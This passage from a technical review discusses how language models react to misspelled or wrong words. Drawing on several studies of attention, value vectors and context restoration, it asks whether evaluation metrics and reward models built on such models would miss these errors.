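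In other respects a metric is the easier case. "Fell" and "rose" can each be one token, so the match scores can be copied position by position from one text to the other, without aligning or splitting tokens. Running "Prices rose sharply" with the attention from "Prices fell sharply" would separate the effect of the new content from the effect of the shift in attention, much as the single-head formula does. It would not show whether low attention keeps the drop small, because testing that requires raising the attention above what either text produces.

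### What predicted a wrong answer?

Zhu and colleagues collected 237 cases from GSM8K in which a model had solved the clean problem, and asked which properties of the misspelled version predicted a wrong answer. When a misspelling affected a number, 77 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent otherwise. In a regression with all the predictors, whether a misspelling affected a number was the only significant predictor. Neither the share of attention on the misspelled tokens (p = 0.65) nor the share of misspelled tokens had a detectable effect of its own.

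A p-value of 0.65 in 237 cases is weak evidence that attention has no effect. In a set of 4,160 cases from four tasks, attention alone did predict failure. A one-standard-deviation increase in attention was associated with 26 percent higher odds of a wrong answer, compared with 93 percent for the same increase in how badly the words had split. But that set mixes prompts with 5 percent of the words misspelled and prompts with 30 percent. More misspellings mean both more attention on them and more wrong answers, so some correlation would appear even if attention had no effect on the answers.

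The corrupted numbers are the part of this work closest to word replacement. Swapping two letters in "problem" gives a non-word, but swapping two digits in 48 gives 84, another valid number. The model then has a different problem to solve, and even a correct solution to it is wrong by the original answer key. Some of the 77 percent must be cases of this kind. A metric that used the wrong number in this way would be sensitive to the error, whereas the complaint about metrics is that they are not sensitive enough to errors in numbers.

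In a further test, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems, then misspelled either the relevant part or an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Across 400 cases, accuracy fell by 21.0 points (interval 14.5 to 28.0) when the relevant part was misspelled and by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2) when the irrelevant sentence was. They report that the misspelled words drew attention in both versions, but not whether they drew equal amounts.

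So a corrupted word can receive attention and leave the answer unchanged because the answer doesn't depend on it. I don't think this carries over well to translation metrics, because a wrong word anywhere in a translation is an error, whereas a model solving a maths problem is right to disregard an irrelevant sentence. The finding is more relevant to reward models, which may learn that some parts of a response matter much more to people than others.

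### From misspellings to wrong words

The restoration experiment covers one task and one error rate, with 100 problems for each combination of model and change. It also depends on misspellings that break words into odd pieces, and a fluent replacement doesn't do that.

One comparison by Zhu and colleagues separates the two. It uses Llama-3.3-70B with 100 questions per task, and the figures are for an error rate of 10 percent. Homophones are real words that sound like the right one, the kind of mistake speech recognition makes. Scanning errors confuse letters that look alike.

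| Error | Splitting of words, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Homophones | 0 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Neighbouring key | 0.035 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Swapped letters | 0.048 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Scanning errors | 0.061 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Homophones, the closest thing here to replaced words, barely changed accuracy, even at twice the error rate. The paper gives no attention figures for them, so it is unclear whether the model gave the wrong words little attention or attended to them and still recovered the intended meaning. Scanning errors split words the most but were also nearly harmless. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the pieces of the split words follow familiar patterns.

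The same robustness would be a fault in a metric. If a translation has "there" where it should have "their", a metric that treats the word as "their" will miss the error.

Fluent wrong words apparently did harm when they changed the meaning. Zhu and colleagues built a corrector that finds misspelled words and replaces them with dictionary words. It restored the original word 67 to 70 percent of the time, but accuracy did not reliably improve for any of the eight combinations of model and task. They attribute this to confident wrong corrections, which replace a visible misspelling with a real word that means something else.

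I would not rely heavily on any single number from the paper. The main results give an accuracy of 0.42 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with 10 percent of the words misspelled by swapped letters. A controlled comparison with the same model, task and error rate gives 0.68, and the paper does not explain the difference.

*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on fluent text. It tested nine models by giving them instructions together with a text that partly contradicted them, for example instructions for vegan cooking and a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. The models followed the instructions in 25.7 percent of their answers, compared with 78.2 percent when the text agreed with the instructions.

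In four of the models, they then took either the attention weights or the value vectors from a run with an agreeing text and put them into the run with the conflicting text. They measured how much the model preferred valid to invalid answers, in log-probability at an early step of the answer. The table shows the effect of each replacement alone as a share of the effect of replacing both.

| Model | Attention weights | Value vectors |
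|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.5% | 82.6% |

Correcting the attention helped a little here, whereas it hurt in the GSM8K experiment. The conflicting texts consist of ordinary words, so the network had no fragments to reassemble. The measure is also finer, because it can detect a slight shift in preference that doesn't change the answer.

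That makes this design the better model for a test on a metric, whose score is also a continuous number. If metrics behaved the same way, most of a score drop would come from the content of the wrong word's vector, and missed errors would more often come from similar vectors than from low attention. However, the value vectors in later layers already contain information that attention brought in earlier, so the two columns don't completely separate attention from content.

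### Raising the attention on function words

The newline test in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* replaces the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before a content word, then measures how much this lowers the probability a small language model assigns to that word. The table shows the number of distances at which this lowered the probability more than replacing the same number of content words did.

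| Model | Articles | Prepositions | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Only prepositions in OPT stand out. With a window of 50 tokens, replacing them lowered the target's probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for content words. But the twofold variation between identical runs is more than enough to account for that difference. The results at the 21 distances are also not independent, because each window contains all the shorter ones.

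The second experiment changes attention directly by adding a fixed amount to the match score of every function word, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, the average attention weight five tokens back rose by 16 to 24 percent. In OPT, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT, they improved slightly at short distances and worsened slightly at long ones. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they seemed to get worse, but that result is based on two runs.

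The paper concludes that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they receive, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. It confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while most of the missing effects are at 40 to 90. Shifting attention in the same direction in every head may also help some heads and disrupt others, leaving no average effect. For a metric, it would therefore be better to raise attention only on the replaced word, and only in heads that the score is known to depend on.

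A third experiment is relevant to MAUVE, whose scores with GPT-2 hardly change when there are errors at the start of a text. It tested whether models could recall a made-up name from one of four facts placed earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84 percent of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent, and GPT-2 in 10 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

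The paper's figures suggest that the gap between OPT and LLaMA fits what the loss of attention with distance would predict, contrary to the paper's own interpretation. Between 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82 percent in OPT, 90 percent in LLaMA and 92 percent in GPT-2, and OPT also recalled the most. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and falling attention can't explain why both larger models did better at longer distances. Still, the result doesn't count against He and colleagues' account of MAUVE.

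### How models recover from replaced words

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* examines how a model can still answer a damaged prompt correctly. It tests five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and a small model with ten attention layers and no feed-forward networks, trained to continue number sequences. For the language models, one kind of damage replaces words with random function words, turning "George wants to warm his hands quickly" into "an wants to warm or a the".

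The paper locates the damage by running the model on the corrupted input and replacing the vectors at some positions in one layer with those from the clean input. In the first layer of the small model, restoring a corrupted position changed the output about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and late in the network nearly all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift from corrupted to intact positions.

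For a metric, this means that raising attention to a wrong word in a late layer would probably come too late, so the early layers are the better place to try it.

The paper also tested attention patterns directly in the small model by making all eight heads in a layer weight every available token equally, one layer at a time for all ten layers. With 30 percent of the numbers set to zero, average accuracy fell from 0.670 to 0.650, and with 10 percent it rose from 0.949 to 0.953. No single layer's choice of tokens seems to matter much for recovery, although the average over ten layers could hide one that does, and each test left the other nine layers unchanged.

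Recovering from a corrupted word helps a chatbot but can make a metric built from one miss the error. When the small model recovered, its final token's vector stayed close to the one from the clean sequence, with a cosine of about 0.95. When it failed, the cosine dropped to about 0.40. A reward model computes its score from this vector, so if the vector barely changes, the score will barely change either, however much attention the wrong word received. In the large models, the cosine was less closely related to recovery, and successes and failures often had similar values.

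The final vector may still contain information about the corruption. In the language models, a simple classifier could distinguish corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, using the last token's vector after the first layer. This was an easy test because many of the prompts had lost at least half their words.

The small model is a better guide to plausible errors. Zeros in a sequence were easy to detect from the first layer, with an AUC of 0.98. For wrong numbers within the sequence's range, the AUC started at 0.60, not far above chance, and reached 0.84 only in the seventh layer. A fluent wrong word is probably more like the second case, so a metric may need several layers of context to detect it.

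Further training can teach a model either to penalize corrupted text or to disregard the corruption. The paper trained the small model on sequences with half the numbers set to zero, but with the original continuation as the target. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell to one half when 40 percent of the numbers were wrong. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90 percent were wrong. SEScore and the retrained COMET also learned from corrupted text, but their labels were different, so they learned to lower their scores instead of disregarding the damage. Chat models presumably learn to disregard errors too, because users make many typos, and a reward model that starts from a chat model may have to unlearn this.
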